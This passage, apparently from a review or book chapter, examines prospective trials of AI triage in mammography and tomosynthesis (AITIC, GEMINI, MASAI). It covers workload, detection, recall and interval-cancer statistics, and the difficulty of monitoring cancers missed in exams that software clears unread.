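In a paired trial, every woman goes through both workflows, so the comparison doesn't depend on who chose which software. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish paired trial, AITIC, conducted with 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. In one workflow, two radiologists read every exam without AI. In the other, the software cleared low-risk exams with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

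| | Result with AI compared with double reading |
|---|---|
| Radiologists' workload | 63.6% lower |
| Cancer detection | 7.3 against 6.3 per 1,000 women (15.2% higher, interval 6.6% to 24.4%) |
| Recall rate | 14.8% higher (interval 9.0% to 20.6%) |

Before the trial, the team set a limit on how much the recall rate could rise for the AI workflow to count as "noninferior", meaning not meaningfully worse. The recall rate did not meet this criterion. The extra cancers detected and extra recalls came almost entirely from ordinary digital mammograms. In tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays, detection and recall stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5%.

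Of the prospective mammography studies here, AITIC comes closest to testing a system that abstains. Its software either answered "normal" or passed the exam on to radiologists, as in the London tuberculosis workflow. The higher detection rate again came from the help radiologists had on the remaining exams, because clearing an exam as normal cannot detect a cancer. The trial measured the combined effect of that help and the clearing, so it does not show how many of the extra recalls came from each.

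The paired design also protected the women, because two radiologists read every mammogram in the standard workflow and could still recall a woman with cancer whose exam the software had cleared. But the design limits what the trial can show about radiologists' behavior, since none of them worked in a department where low-risk exams had been permanently removed from the reading list.

The Scottish GEMINI evaluation shows why it matters to count the exams that software will not read at all. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran a different product beside routine double reading. The software did not read 1,260 exams (10.4%) that fell outside its intended use, and the analysis covered the other 10,889 women. Among them, the main workflow raised cancer detection by 10.4% and could have cut human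 readings by up to 31%.

The team points out that these gains would be smaller if measured across everyone who attended. If the excluded women had cancer as often as the others, the gain in detection would be about 9% and the reduction in readings about 28%. This correction is modest, but it would grow quickly in a clinic with more implants, older machines or other features that the software cannot handle.

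GEMINI's software flagged 14.6% of exams, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. The vendor had advised recalibrating it first, but the team had no time, so GEMINI had the same threshold problem that Kelly and colleagues met in London. The 11 extra cancers came from 1,345 exams that the software flagged after two radiologists had decided against recall. Double reading therefore misses cancers too, so it is an imperfect standard for judging the exams that software clears.

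### MASAI

The strongest evidence on AI in breast screening is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to ordinary double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report its main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next screen or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one.

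| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which was its goal. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the data are also consistent with no reduction or a small increase.

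In MASAI, a radiologist read every exam, so the software's coverage was zero and the trial did not test abstention. The software was used for triage, giving each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the exams that scored 10 and one read the rest, with the software's marks visible for scores of 8 and above. In an interim analysis, this cut the reading workload by 44%. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists, since the workflow still needs at least one.

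The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total found at screening or in the interval after it. It was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the interval. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about that many. Most of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that the next screen would have caught, or that would have stayed symptom-free for longer or forever. Earlier detection may still help many of these women, and the higher sensitivity held for invasive cancers. The next screening round should show how many of the cancers in the AI group were only found earlier.

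### Cancers on exams that nobody reads

In all of these studies, at least one radiologist read every exam that the software cleared or could have cleared:

| Study | Exams the software cleared | Human readers of those exams | Follow-up for missed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues | 63%, in simulation | The original radiologists | None; the study left out interval cancers |
| Verboom's team | Part of the 38% it answered, in simulation | The original radiologists | 34 interval cancers in the full dataset |
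| PRAIM | 59% of the AI group, as advice | Two radiologists | Two to three years, still to come |
| AITIC | Low-risk exams, in one of two workflows | Two radiologists in the other workflow | Not a main outcome |
| MASAI | None | One or two radiologists | Two years |

Like the Ugandan study, a programme that stops reading the cleared exams cannot tell from its own records whom it missed. In breast screening, a missed cancer may cause a lump within months or go undetected until the next mammogram, so PRAIM needs two to three years of follow-up and GEMINI, in a country that screens every three years, needs three.

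Even long follow-up will not detect a small harm. If all 20 cancers found among the tagged exams in PRAIM had been missed and later appeared as interval cancers, they would have added about 0.08 per 1,000 women in the AI group. That is an increase of about 4% over MASAI's interval cancer rate of 1.76 per 1,000, and a trial would need more than four million women in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. MASAI, with 106,000 women, could rule out only increases of about 18% or more. A screening programme that wants to stop reading low-risk exams will have to accept some uncertainty about whether interval cancers rise by a few percent, or set the threshold low enough that the unread exams contain almost no cancers radiologists would have found.

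Reading a random sample of cleared exams takes less work, but it mainly detects gross failures. At PRAIM's rate of 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged exams, a sample of 5,000 has about an even chance of containing none. The sample would reveal a faulty update or a broken scanner connection that suddenly cleared one cancer in every ten exams. A programme would still need to link its records to a cancer registry to notice a slow decline.

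Software changes before follow-up is complete. Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM's 20 months of screening and replaced the underlying models three times. By the time the interval cancers are known, radiologists may be using a version that was never run on those women's exams. The developers therefore need to keep each version's scores and run new versions on the old exams. This is again a retrospective test, but with complete follow-up.

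### Which systems these trials tested

The mammography systems in PRAIM and MASAI were commercial products, and their developers disclose only part of how they built them. For PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues describe convolutional networks trained on more than two million mammograms, with radiologists' outlines on over 200,000 of them. They do not say whether the networks started from ImageNet weights or random ones. MASAI's system was trained on more than 200,000 exams from over ten countries. Pretraining may matter little with that much labelled data, as Raghu and colleagues found for retinal photographs.

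These results therefore provide little evidence about a classifier that a hospital adapts from a public network with a few thousand images. The Pap smear ensemble, the chest X-ray systems, the breast ultrasound classifier and the prostate MRI network all used stored images, and nobody acted on their abstentions. No published prospective trial appears to have tested an abstaining classifier whose developers reported using transfer learning. A developer could run the first such trial by borrowing AITIC's design, having clinicians read every image as usual while the classifier answers or abstains in parallel, recording a three-by-two table against a reference test, and following the cleared patients for as long as the disease can stay hidden.
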